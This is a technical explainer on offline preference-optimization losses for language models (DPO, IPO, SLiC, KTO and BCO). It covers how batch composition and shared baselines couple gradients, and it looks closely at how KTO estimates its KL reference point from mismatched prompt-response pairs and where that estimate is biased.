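# Batch composition and baseline estimation in offline preference losses

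## How offline preference losses use a batch

An offline preference loss is an objective for training a language model to favor some responses over others, using a fixed collection of responses that people or programs have already judged. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that "offline" means the data do not come from interaction with the model during training. Developers use these losses to make a pretrained model more helpful or less harmful. They take less computation than reinforcement learning, which needs fresh samples from the model throughout training.

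Each training step updates the model using a batch, which is a small group of examples. With many losses, the grouping only adds some random noise. Other losses compare each example with the others in its batch, so the same example can have a strong effect in one batch and a weak effect in another.

### Policies, log-ratios and data

Researchers call the model in training the policy. They write π_θ(y|x) for the probability of response y after prompt x, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The log-ratio compares the two:

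r(x,y) = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

The log-ratio is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. If the policy makes a response twice as likely as the reference model does, the log-ratio is 0.69 nats. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so small changes add up. Raising every token's probability by 5% in a 200-token response gives a log-ratio of about 9.8 nats.

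The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, for a given prompt, is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy itself:

KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π_θ}[r(x,y)]

This average cannot be negative, even though a single log-ratio can be. The guarantee depends on where the responses come from, because averaging log-ratios over responses that someone else wrote gives a different quantity, which can be negative.

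Preference data can be paired or unpaired. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the company's open-source training library TRL, illustrates both with the prompt "The sky is". A paired example holds a preferred response, "blue", and a rejected one, "green". An unpaired example holds one response and a label, good or bad. Preferred responses and those labeled good are positive examples; the rest are negative. Any n pairs can be split into 2n unpaired examples, but unpaired examples often can't be combined into pairs, because a user who clicks thumbs-down on an answer has usually not seen another answer to the same prompt.

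### The DPO loss

Most of the field's losses descend from direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with a goal that reinforcement learning from human feedback already used: find a policy that earns a high reward R(x,y) without moving far from the reference model. For one prompt, the policy π should maximize

E_{y∼π}[R(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

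where β is the price of each nat of divergence. The best policy has a closed form:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β)

The partition function Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Written in terms of π_opt, the objective is β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_opt). Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the best policy.

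For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, to which the reference model gives equal probability. If β is 0.5, then Z(x) is 4.19, and the best policy gives the better response a probability of 0.88, which brings the objective to 0.717. A policy that always gave the better response would earn more reward, but its larger divergence penalty would lower the objective to 0.653.

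For a real model the sum in Z(x) runs over every possible response, so even estimating it is expensive. DPO avoids the problem. Solving the formula for the reward gives

R(x,y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, puts the probability that a judge prefers y_w to y_l at σ(R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^−z). Both rewards contain β log Z(x), because both responses answer the same prompt, and the subtraction removes it. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy in training in place of π_opt and fitted it to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood. For one pair the loss is

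L_DPO = −log σ(β[r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)])

The β log Z(x) term cancels only between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to both rewards in the two-response example leaves the best policy and the probability of each preference unchanged, but raises β log Z(x) from 0.717 to 10.717. The extra 10 cancels when the two responses are compared with each other, but it would remain if either were compared with a response to a different prompt.

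### Each pair carries its own baseline

A baseline is any quantity that a method subtracts from an example's reward or log-ratio before computing the loss. DPO has one, though its formula does not label it as such. The gradient for one pair is

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−β[r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)]) · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The σ factor sets the strength of the push and depends only on the preferred log-ratio minus the rejected one.

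Suppose β is 0.1 and the preferred response has a log-ratio of 5 nats. If the rejected response also has a log-ratio of 5, the factor is 0.50. If the rejected response's log-ratio is −15, the policy already separates the two by 20 nats and the factor falls to 0.12. If it is 25, the policy ranks the two in the wrong order and the factor rises to 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

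In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe DPO as using each rejected response as the reference point for the preferred response it is paired with. Their method, KTO, works on unpaired data, and its reference point is an estimate of the KL divergence shared by many examples. The rejected response in DPO is an unusual baseline because the loss also changes its probability. The preferred response is likewise a baseline for the rejected one.

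Each pair in DPO supplies its own baseline, so the loss depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected log-ratios. Log-ratios of 5 and −15 give the same loss as −5 and −25, although in the second case the policy has made the preferred response less likely than it was at the start. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's implementation, notes that DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected responses less likely, not by making preferred ones more likely.

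Other paired losses keep the same subtraction but apply a different function to the result. Tang and colleagues write several of them as f(u), where u = β[r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)]. DPO uses log(1+e^−u), identity preference optimization (IPO) uses (u−1)², and the comparison part of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses max(0, 1−u). These functions have different effects on a pair that the policy already separates well. At u = 3, the DPO loss still favors increasing u, but its gradient is about a tenth as large as at u = 0. The SLiC comparison term has zero gradient there, and the IPO loss favors decreasing u. Each of these losses can be computed for one pair without using any other pair.

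### Batches, microbatches and accumulation

In plain stochastic gradient descent, the optimizer averages the gradients of the examples in a batch and moves the parameters a small distance against that average. Large batches often do not fit in a processor's memory, so developers use gradient accumulation. They divide the batch into microbatches, each of which goes through the model in one forward pass on one device, and sum the gradients before taking a step. The effective batch is all the examples that contribute to one step. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* describes a setup with 8 examples per device and 4 accumulation steps, which gives an effective batch of 32. With two devices, it would be 64.

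The same guide describes the resulting update as identical to that of one large batch, which is true only if the loss has the right structure and the code scales it correctly. For example, a loss that averages over tokens might be computed on one microbatch of 100 tokens and another of 900. Averaging within each microbatch and then averaging the two results gives a token in the short microbatch nine times the weight of a token in the long one. Hugging Face's trainer can avoid this by dividing by the token count of the whole effective batch. DPO averages over pairs, so the problem doesn't arise when microbatches have equal numbers of pairs.

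### Separable losses

A separable loss is a sum of terms that each depend on one example or one pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC are separable, and so is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. Write ℓ_i for the term from example i, in a dataset of N examples. The gradient from a batch of size B is

g_B = (1/B) Σ_{i in batch} ∇ℓ_i

If every example is equally likely to enter the batch, the expected value of g_B is (1/N) Σ_i ∇ℓ_i, the gradient over the whole dataset, which does not depend on B.

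Averaging gradients over a larger batch reduces their variance without changing their expected value. In a model with one parameter, four examples might have gradients of 4, 2, −1 and −1, with a mean of 1. The six possible batches of two have mean gradients of 3, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which also average 1. The standard deviation falls from 2.12 for batches of one to 1.22 for batches of two, and a batch of all four always gives exactly 1. For a large dataset, the variance falls in proportion to 1/B, where B is the batch size.

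Batch size can affect training even when the expected gradient stays the same. A small batch allows more steps on the same data, and optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each update by a running average of squared gradients, respond to the gradient's noise as well as its mean. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) show how much of the apparent harm from small batches can come from the optimizer. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with batches of 1 and 512 and reached a similar lowest loss with both. For the batch of 1, they lengthened Adam's running average so that it still covered the same number of tokens. Their experiments used next-token prediction, but the result is consistent with separability, which implies that batch size does not change the objective.

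### Coupled losses

In a coupled loss, one example's gradient depends on the other examples in the batch. A shared baseline is enough to cause this. For example, a loss might compare each log-ratio r(x,y) with b, the average log-ratio in the batch. If the loss for a positive example is −log σ(β[r(x,y) − b]) and b is treated as a constant when taking the gradient, the loss pushes r(x,y) up with strength β times σ(−β[r(x,y) − b]).

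Let β be 0.1, and let A be a positive example with a log-ratio of 10 nats. Examples B and C, with log-ratios of −10 and 50 nats, are also available.

| Batch | Baseline b | σ factor for A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.27 |
| A and C | 30 | 0.88 |

The prompt, response, label and model parameters for A are the same in both rows, yet the push on A is more than three times as strong when A shares a batch with C as when it shares one with B. The policy appears to favor A enough already when B is in the batch, but not when C is.

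Drawing batches at random does not remove the effect, because the expected gradient still depends on batch size. When A is alone in a batch, it is its own baseline, and its factor is 0.50 whatever its log-ratio. The factor averages 0.57 over the two batches of two that contain A, and it is 0.66 in a batch of all three examples, where b is 16.7. Part of this shift comes from including A in its own baseline, but the mean factor still changes when A is left out: it is 0.55 with one other example and 0.73 with two. This happens because σ is nonlinear, so the average of its values differs from its value at the average.

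Gradient accumulation does not remove the coupling either. If b is computed separately in each microbatch, 16 microbatches of 2 give an effective batch of 32 but 16 baselines, each from two examples. KTO computes its reference point in each microbatch, so Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* warns that a large effective batch will not fix the KL estimate if each step's own batch is poor. Coupling can also occur with paired data. Most loss types in TRL's DPO trainer treat each pair separately, but AOT compares sorted quantiles from the batch, and Hugging Face advises that larger batches on each processor help.

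The harm from ignoring a coupling is easiest to see in contrastive learning, which trains a model to match related items and separate unrelated ones. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup*, trained a system to find the passage that answers a question. Each question's loss contains a sum over all the passages in the batch. A true batch of 128 questions gave a top-five accuracy of 68.6%, while accumulating gradients over 16 batches of 8, for the same effective size, gave 64.3%. The training task was easier in the smaller batches because each question had fewer wrong passages to reject.

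Gao and colleagues got the large-batch result on a single consumer graphics card in two passes. The first pass computes the representations of all 128 examples and the loss between them, and the second sends the gradients back through the model a few examples at a time. The update is exactly the same as the large-batch update, but takes about 20% longer to run. The same approach would work for a shared baseline, since the first pass could compute b over the whole effective batch.

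Another remedy is to rewrite the loss. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) replaced the batch-wide sum used in matching images to captions with a separate yes-or-no term for every image-caption pair. The new loss did much better than the old one at batch sizes below about 16,000, and the gap closed above that. Batch size still sets the ratio of negative to positive terms, because a batch of n images and their captions yields n matching pairs and n(n−1) mismatched ones. The imbalance was severe enough that Zhai and colleagues added a bias term, starting at −10, to keep the negatives from dominating the first training steps.

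### What a baseline does in reinforcement learning

Baselines have a longer history in policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, and much of the intuition about them comes from there. These methods are on-policy in their basic form: the policy writes a response, the response earns a reward, and the update follows

E_{y∼π_θ}[(R(x,y) − b(x)) ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

The baseline b(x) may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled response. It contributes b(x) times Σ_y π_θ(y|x) ∇log π_θ(y|x) to the expected update. That sum equals Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Subtracting a baseline therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

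Subtracting a baseline can greatly change the updates from individual samples. Suppose a policy with one parameter chooses between two responses with equal probability, ∇log π_θ is 0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other, and their rewards are 11 and 9. Without a baseline, the sampled updates are 5.5 and −4.5. Their mean is 0.5, so most of each update is noise. With a baseline of 10, both sampled updates are 0.5.

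Baselines do more than reduce variance, which is the usual explanation for why they help. In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei and colleagues (2023) studied natural policy gradient, which divides each sampled reward by the probability of the action that earned it. Its updates have unbounded variance with or without a baseline. Without one, a run of unlucky samples can make an inferior action so likely that the policy permanently stops trying others. Subtracting the policy's expected reward prevents this and guarantees convergence to the best action, given a suitable learning rate. Mei and colleagues conclude that the baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive, without changing the expected update.

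The proof that a baseline does not change the expected gradient assumes that the responses come from the current policy. Offline responses do not, so the terms the baseline adds to the gradient may not sum to zero. Many preference losses also put the baseline inside a nonlinear function such as σ, where it changes the weight of each example. Any coupled loss or shared baseline therefore raises three questions. How much noise does an estimate from a handful of examples add to each update? Does the baseline keep training stable, or can it drift until some examples dominate and others stop contributing? Once the noise has averaged out, how do the baseline and the balance of positive and negative examples change the behavior the model learns?

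## The KL reference point in KTO and its estimate from mismatched pairs

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), the loss for unpaired data, is based on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. The theory holds that people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, and that each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Ethayarajh and colleagues applied both ideas to language models. In KTO, the outcome is a response's log-ratio r(x,y), and the reference point z0 is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model.

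KTO assumes that people judge a response against everything the policy might have written for the same prompt, rather than against a single rejected response as in DPO. It therefore uses the KL divergence, which is the policy's average log-ratio over its own responses, as the reference point.

### The KTO loss

For a prompt x, the reference point is

z0 = KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

and the value of a response is

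v(x,y) = λ_D σ(β[r(x,y) − z0]) for a positive example

v(x,y) = λ_U σ(β[z0 − r(x,y)]) for a negative example

The loss is the average shortfall from the highest possible value:

L_KTO = E[λ_y − v(x,y)]

Here λ_D and λ_U are class weights, both 1 by default, and λ_y is the one that applies to the example. With both weights at 1, the loss is 1 − σ(β[r − z0]) for a positive example and σ(β[r − z0]) for a negative one. As the log-ratio r increases, the positive loss falls from 1 to 0 and the negative loss increases from 0 to 1.

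Kahneman and Tversky raised the distance from the reference point to a power, and the median power in their experiments with monetary gambles was 0.88. Ethayarajh and colleagues found this power function numerically unstable in training and replaced it with σ. The slope of the power function grows without limit near the reference point. Training begins at that point because the policy is still a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and so is z0.

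### Why the gradient peaks at the reference point

KTO treats z0 as a constant when it computes the gradient. For one example the gradient is then

∇ℓ = ∓ λ_y β σ′(β[r(x,y) − z0]) ∇log π_θ(y|x)

with a minus sign for positive examples and a plus sign for negative ones. The label sets the direction of the push. The weight λ_y β σ′(β[r − z0]) sets its strength.

The slope of σ is σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which peaks at 0.25 when u = 0 and falls off equally on both sides. If β is 0.1, an example has its full weight when its log-ratio equals z0, half that weight when the log-ratio is 17.6 nats from z0, and a tenth at about 36 nats.

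When r is far above z0 for a positive example, the policy already strongly favors the response, and the loss is close to 0. When r is far below z0, the policy has moved strongly against a response that someone labeled good. The loss is then close to 1, but the curve is flat there too, so a small increase in r hardly changes the loss.

DPO's gradient factor, by contrast, does not shrink on examples that the policy gets badly wrong. With β at 0.1, DPO's logarithmic loss would give a positive example 60 nats below its baseline a factor of 0.998, almost the maximum. KTO gives the same example a factor of 0.0025, which is 1% of KTO's maximum.

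Ethayarajh and colleagues state as a proposition that the example's contribution to the gradient goes to zero as r − z0 goes to plus or minus infinity, provided that ∇log π_θ(y|x) stays bounded. The proposition needs this condition because the weight multiplies that gradient. The weight shrinks exponentially, so only an exponentially growing gradient could offset it.

KTO largely ignores a positive example with a very low log-ratio. The KTO paper notes that this can help, because human feedback contains many mistakes and such an example may be mislabeled. But KTO also ignores correct examples that are hard to learn, so it can underfit. To counter this, the paper suggests a lower β, which widens the peak, and more passes through the data.

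The reference point z0 determines which examples count as too hard. At β = 0.1, a positive example with a log-ratio of −20 has a σ′ of 0.105 if z0 is 0 and 0.018 if z0 is 20.

### What it means to hold z0 constant

Ethayarajh and colleagues stop the gradient through z0 to make training more stable, and they say that z0 exists purely to control loss saturation. If gradients flowed through z0, the model could lower the loss on positive examples by reducing z0 and on negative examples by raising it. Because KTO estimates z0 from prompts joined to unrelated responses, the model would also be training partly on the probability of those responses.

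They also give an intuition for how KTO works. If the model bluntly raises the log-ratio of a positive response, the KL divergence also rises and the loss does not improve, so the model must learn what specifically makes the response good. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025) similarly say that the KL baseline in *Step-KTO* prevents the model from gaining reward merely by diverging from the reference.

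This is right about the value of the loss, but not about its gradient. Suppose a blunt change adds 40 nats to both a positive example's log-ratio and z0. The difference r − z0 stays the same, so the loss and the weight do too, and the next step pushes the response up as hard as the last one did. No term in the gradient lowers the KL divergence, because the gradient treats z0 as a constant. If z0 were fixed at 0 instead, an example that started at a log-ratio of 0 would now have a σ′ of 0.018, and the push would nearly have stopped. For positive examples, a reference point that rises with the policy's drift therefore removes the slowdown that a fixed one would provide.

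Stopping the gradient through z0 also means that z0 affects the update only through the curvature of σ. If the value were r − z0, an example's weight would not depend on its log-ratio, and z0 would drop out of the gradient.

### Estimating z0 from a microbatch

Computing z0 as defined would require sampling responses from the policy throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead reuse the responses already in the microbatch. They shift them by one place, so that the first prompt gets the second response, the second prompt gets the third, and the last prompt gets the first. Each prompt now has a response that was written for a different prompt. The policy and the reference model both score these mismatched pairs, which takes an extra forward pass. For a microbatch of m examples, the estimate is

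ẑ0 = max(0, (1/m) Σ_i r(x_i, y_{i+1}))

where y_{m+1} stands for y_1. All m examples use this one number as their baseline, and no gradient passes through it.

A microbatch of four might give these values:

| Mismatched pair | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response 2 | 1.2 |
| Prompt 2, response 3 | −0.6 |
| Prompt 3, response 4 | 3.0 |
| Prompt 4, response 1 | −1.6 |

The log-ratios sum to 2.0 and average 0.5, so ẑ0 is 0.5. If the third log-ratio were 0.4, the average would be −0.15. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the estimator would return 0.

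The 2025 source code of Hugging Face's KTO trainer shifts the responses in the other direction, giving the first prompt the last response. The direction makes no difference on average. According to a comment in the code, the baseline should use the same set of responses as the examples. A change that makes a response more likely after any prompt then affects both terms of the subtraction, the example's reward and the baseline.

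Hugging Face's current documentation also requires each device to process more than one example at a time, because shifting a single response leaves it with its own prompt. The trainer must read the data sequentially to keep the mismatched pairs stable. The order of the dataset therefore determines which examples share a baseline.

### Why the pairs are mismatched

Averaging the log-ratios of the original, matched pairs would avoid the extra forward pass. Ethayarajh and colleagues reject this because people often choose the responses in a dataset as clear examples of good or bad output. Training pushes the log-ratios of these responses far from zero, so they are not typical of the log-ratios for text the policy generates.

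A matched average would also depend on the mix of labels in the microbatch. If positive examples have reached log-ratios of 20 and negative examples −20, a microbatch with three positives and one negative averages 10. One with one positive and three negatives averages −10, which the clamp raises to 0. The baseline would differ by 10 nats between the two microbatches even though the policy is the same.

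The guide to the code library that accompanies KTO, *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, contains a version with matched pairs, as a teaching example labeled as not the actual KTO. This version averages the log-ratios of positive and negative examples separately and uses each average as that group's baseline, or zero if the average is negative. If the positive examples are at 15, 20 and 25 nats, their baseline is 20. If training moves them to 35, 40 and 45, the baseline rises to 40 and their weights stay the same. The weights of positive examples therefore never shrink as a group. The average for negative examples soon falls below zero, so their baseline is 0 and their weights shrink normally.

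Mismatching can fail when neighboring examples share a prompt, as they may when a developer splits paired data into single responses. If a microbatch of two holds the preferred and rejected responses to one prompt, the shift only swaps them. Each response is still paired with a prompt it answers, so the estimate is an average over matched pairs, which KTO was designed to avoid.

### Where the estimate departs from the KL divergence

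Ethayarajh and colleagues call their estimate biased but convenient. The bias has several sources, and they do not all point the same way.

The responses come from the dataset rather than the policy, which can change the sign of the average log-ratio. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.88 and 0.12, so their log-ratios are 0.57 and −1.43. The average weighted by the policy's probabilities is the KL divergence, 0.33 nats, but the average weighted by the reference model's probabilities is −0.43 nats. A dataset whose responses resemble the reference model's outputs will therefore tend to give a negative average, which the clamp sets to zero.

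A more refined formula, such as the k3 estimator often used in reinforcement learning code, does not solve this. k3 averages e^(−r) + r − 1, which is never negative. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, prove that k3 is unbiased when the policy draws the sampled token. In the two-response example, k3 averages 0.33 over the policy's responses, which is the correct value, but 0.94 over the reference model's.

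Training on data from another model can hurt KTO. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a DeepSeek coding model with KTO, once on programs it had written itself and once on programs from a Qwen model. Its pass rate on the LiveCodeBench programming test was 12.7% with its own programs and 11.2% with Qwen's. In runs with a different model, KTO's score on that test varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so the difference is probably real. With Qwen's programs, the score on BigCodeBench Hard fell from 12.2% to 11.5%, a difference of one task out of 148, and the score on the easier HumanEval rose slightly. Nechnech and colleagues attribute the lower scores to noisier log-ratios, but those would disturb each example's own log-ratio as well as the shared baseline, so the evidence doesn't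 isolate the baseline's effect.

The estimate is also biased because the responses answer other prompts. After a question about tax law, a recipe for bread is extremely unlikely under both models. Its log-ratio reflects changes that apply to text in general, such as a shift in tone, but little of what the policy has learned about tax questions. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the policy may learn to make undesirable responses less likely after any prompt, which may make the estimate too low. If two undesirable responses in a microbatch have mismatched log-ratios of −8 and two desirable ones have 2, the average is −3 and ẑ0 is clamped to 0, even if the policy differs greatly from the reference model on the training prompts.

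KTO also uses one value of z0 for all prompts, although z0 is defined separately for each prompt. Later work sometimes defines z0 as a shared value. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, defines it as a global baseline that averages the KL divergence over the prompts in the dataset. Suppose the true divergence is 2 nats for one prompt and 38 for another, and a positive response to each has the typical log-ratio for its prompt, also 2 and 38. At β = 0.1, each response would get the full σ′ of 0.25 with separate baselines, but only 0.12 with a shared baseline of 20, because both log-ratios are 18 nats away from it.

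A similar problem arises within a response. Log-ratios add up over tokens, so a baseline for a whole solution is on the wrong scale for one line of it. Lin and colleagues label each step of a mathematical solution as right or wrong and give the steps a separate KL baseline. Nechnech and colleagues do the same for the functions in a program. Both methods improved on ordinary KTO in most comparisons, but they also added new labels, so these comparisons don't show whether the finer baselines caused the gains.

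Finally, the clamp raises the estimate. It replaces negative averages with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so errors in the two directions no longer cancel. If the unclamped average were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the clamped value would average 0.40 nats, and its standard deviation would fall to 0.58. With an unclamped standard deviation of 10 nats, the upward bias would be 4 nats, so the noisier averages from small microbatches produce more bias.

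The net error can have either sign. Hugging Face's trainer logs the estimate as "kl", but a value near zero does not show that the policy has stayed close to the reference model.

### How z0 shifts the balance between the classes

In the microbatch of four above, ẑ0 was 0.5, which moves the argument of σ′ by only 0.05 at β = 0.1. A larger reference point has a much larger effect, and the effect differs between the two classes. The table shows this for a positive example with a log-ratio of 20 and a negative example with a log-ratio of −20. Its last column gives the effective proportion of positives, which here is the positive example's share of the two examples' combined weight.

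| z0 | σ′ for the positive | σ′ for the negative | Effective proportion of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.109 | 0.101 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.197 | 0.045 | 81% |
| 20 | 0.250 | 0.018 | 93% |
| 40 | 0.105 | 0.002 | 98% |

With z0 at 0, both examples are 20 nats from the peak. With z0 at 20, the positive example is at the peak and the negative one is 40 nats away, so the positive example has 14 times the negative one's weight. With z0 at 40, the positive example is back to its original weight, but the negative one has almost no influence.

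The same happens whenever the two classes are separated symmetrically around zero, because any positive z0 is closer to the positive examples than to the negative ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe half of this effect when they write that the non-negativity of the KL term lets negative examples saturate faster. Because the estimate is clamped at zero, it can never be closer to the negative examples in this case.

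The tilt depends on how far apart the two examples' log-ratios are. If both were still 0, a z0 of 20 would give each example a σ′ of 0.105, and the balance would stay even. A reference point that grows during training therefore acts like a class weight that changes over time, on top of the fixed weights λ_D and λ_U that the developer chose.

An error in z0 matters much more when β is high. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend values of β from 0.01, for models already fine-tuned on the same data, up to 0.5, for models that already perform very well. At β = 0.01, an error of 10 nats moves the argument of σ′ by 0.1, which is negligible. At β = 0.5, the same error moves it by 5, enough to cut the weight of an example at the peak of σ′ to under 3% of its maximum.

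### What happens without the reference point

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the effect of z0 by fixing it at 0. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned to follow instructions, for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences. Their benchmarks included GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which contains difficult reasoning tasks.

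| Benchmark | KTO | KTO with z0 = 0 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 53.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 52.6 | 49.0 | 44.1 |
| TydiQA (multilingual questions) | 31.2 | 29.0 | 36.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 12.5 | 12.1 | 7.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.9 | 30.7 | 30.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 58.2 |

Removing z0 lowered all six scores, by 1.8 points on average, including drops of 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. KTO without a reference point still scored higher than DPO on every benchmark except TydiQA, where standard KTO also scored below DPO.

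The four-point fall on GSM8K is weaker evidence than it looks. Every GSM8K score in these experiments is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions. Four points would then be eight questions, and the standard error of the difference would be about five points if the two scores are treated as independent. All six scores moved the same way, which is more persuasive than any single score, though three of the changes were under half a point.

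Other changes to the loss lowered scores more. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced 1 − σ with −log σ, so that badly misjudged examples no longer lost weight, the score fell to 42.5 on GSM8K and 43.2 on BBH. When they made the value linear, so that no example lost weight and z0 had no influence, BBH fell to 6.1. In these runs, whether the weight shrank mattered more than the exact point from which it shrank.

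The comparison is also between the estimate and zero rather than the true KL divergence, so it doesn't show whether the estimate's biases hurt performance. A fixed positive constant might have worked equally well, since it would also have shifted the balance toward positive examples.

### When zero is good enough

Ethayarajh and colleagues allow z0 = 0 only when the developer has already fine-tuned the model on the same responses that later serve as positive examples, and uses that fine-tuned model as the reference. The policy then has little left to learn from the positive examples. It mostly takes probability away from undesirable responses and spreads it over others, so the KL estimate quickly approaches zero. Otherwise, they say, estimating the KL is necessary. This applies to the Zephyr experiment, because the model's earlier fine-tuning used a different dataset, UltraChat.

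Their reasoning holds for the true KL divergence as well as for the estimate. Suppose the reference model gives undesirable responses a total probability of 5%. If the policy cuts this to 1% and spreads the difference proportionally over the other responses, the KL divergence is only 0.025 nats. Eliminating the undesirable responses entirely would raise it to 0.051. The log-ratios of these responses can fall without limit, but they barely affect the KL divergence because the policy so rarely produces the responses.

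Fixing z0 at 0 also makes KTO separable and saves the extra forward pass.

Hugging Face's trainer offers a related loss, "apo_zero_unpaired", that also leaves out the KL term. Its documentation recommends this loss when the positive responses are better than the model's default output. This condition differs from the one above and is in some cases nearly its opposite, because a model that has already learned from the positive responses may produce responses about as good. If the positive responses are much better than the model's own, training should raise their log-ratios considerably. With z0 at 0, their weights will shrink as the log-ratios rise.

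### Does the bias resemble human judgment?

Ethayarajh and colleagues also defend the estimate by arguing that the human reference point is biased too. A person judging a response does not know everything the model might have written. They expect such a person to rely on the availability heuristic, Tversky and Kahneman's term for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The person would give too much weight to responses they had recently rated, whether or not those responses suited the current prompt.

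This is a fair reply to the objection that ẑ0 should equal the KL divergence exactly. If z0 stands for a person's expectations, the exact KL divergence is not necessarily the right value. But the argument does not support this particular estimate. The responses in a microbatch are not the ones the annotator had recently seen. Many people may have contributed to the dataset, months before training, and the order of the data and the processor's memory determine which examples are grouped together. Increasing the microbatch size from two to eight changes the baseline even though the annotators' expectations stay the same.

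The heuristic also conflicts with the reason for using mismatched pairs. People most easily recall striking examples, such as a dataset's clearest successes and failures. An estimate modeled on human memory would therefore give extra weight to the large log-ratios these responses have after their own prompts. KTO uses mismatched pairs to avoid those log-ratios because they are unrepresentative.

Ethayarajh and colleagues claim little psychological accuracy for the loss. They write that Kahneman and Tversky's value function, which describes monetary gambles, almost certainly differs from how people perceive the quality of text.

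## Moving averages, learned values and other replacements for the KL estimate

KTO's reference point takes an extra forward pass to estimate, depends on which examples share a microbatch, and cannot fall below zero. Researchers have tried replacing it with averages of log-ratios that training already computes, with a fixed zero, and with values that a second network learns for each prompt.

### A classification loss that bounds DPO

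Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) gets its baseline from a comparison with DPO. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) first treats the policy as a classifier that gives each response a probability σ(βr(x,y)) of being good. The classifier's loss is binary cross-entropy (BCE), the standard loss for yes-or-no classification, which is −log σ(βr) for a positive example and −log σ(−βr) for a negative one.

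This loss needs no pairs, but adding it up over a pair shows how it relates to DPO. Write a for βr(x,y_w) and b for −βr(x,y_l). The DPO loss is log(1 + e^−(a+b)), and the BCE loss for the same two responses is

log(1 + e^−a) + log(1 + e^−b) = log(1 + e^−(a+b) + e^−a + e^−b)

The logarithm on the right contains everything in the DPO loss's logarithm plus e^−a + e^−b, which Jung and colleagues call the error term. This term is always positive, so BCE is an upper bound on the DPO loss.

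Subtracting the same baseline δ from both log-ratios preserves the bound, because δ cancels in a + b. But it changes the error term to

e^(−β[r(x,y_w) − δ]) + e^(β[r(x,y_l) − δ])

The product of these two numbers is e^(−β[r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)]), whatever the value of δ. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, which here requires

δ = [r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)] / 2

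For one pair, the shift δ that minimizes BCE is the midpoint of the two log-ratios. If β is 0.1 and the log-ratios have fallen to −30 for the preferred response and −50 for the rejected one, the DPO loss is 0.13. BCE is 3.06 with δ at 0, and 0.63 with δ at the midpoint of −40.

With the baseline δ at its ideal value, the midpoint, the BCE loss for a pair equals 2 log(1 + e^(−β[r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)]/2)), which is twice the DPO loss with β halved. As in DPO, no pair affects any other. BCO differs because unpaired data have no midpoints.

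### What a shared midpoint loses

BCO replaces the midpoint of each pair with a midpoint between the two classes:

δ = ½ (mean log-ratio of positive examples + mean log-ratio of negative examples)

Jung and colleagues smooth δ with an exponential moving average, which blends each new batch's value with those from earlier steps. The loss already uses these log-ratios, so δ takes almost no extra computation.

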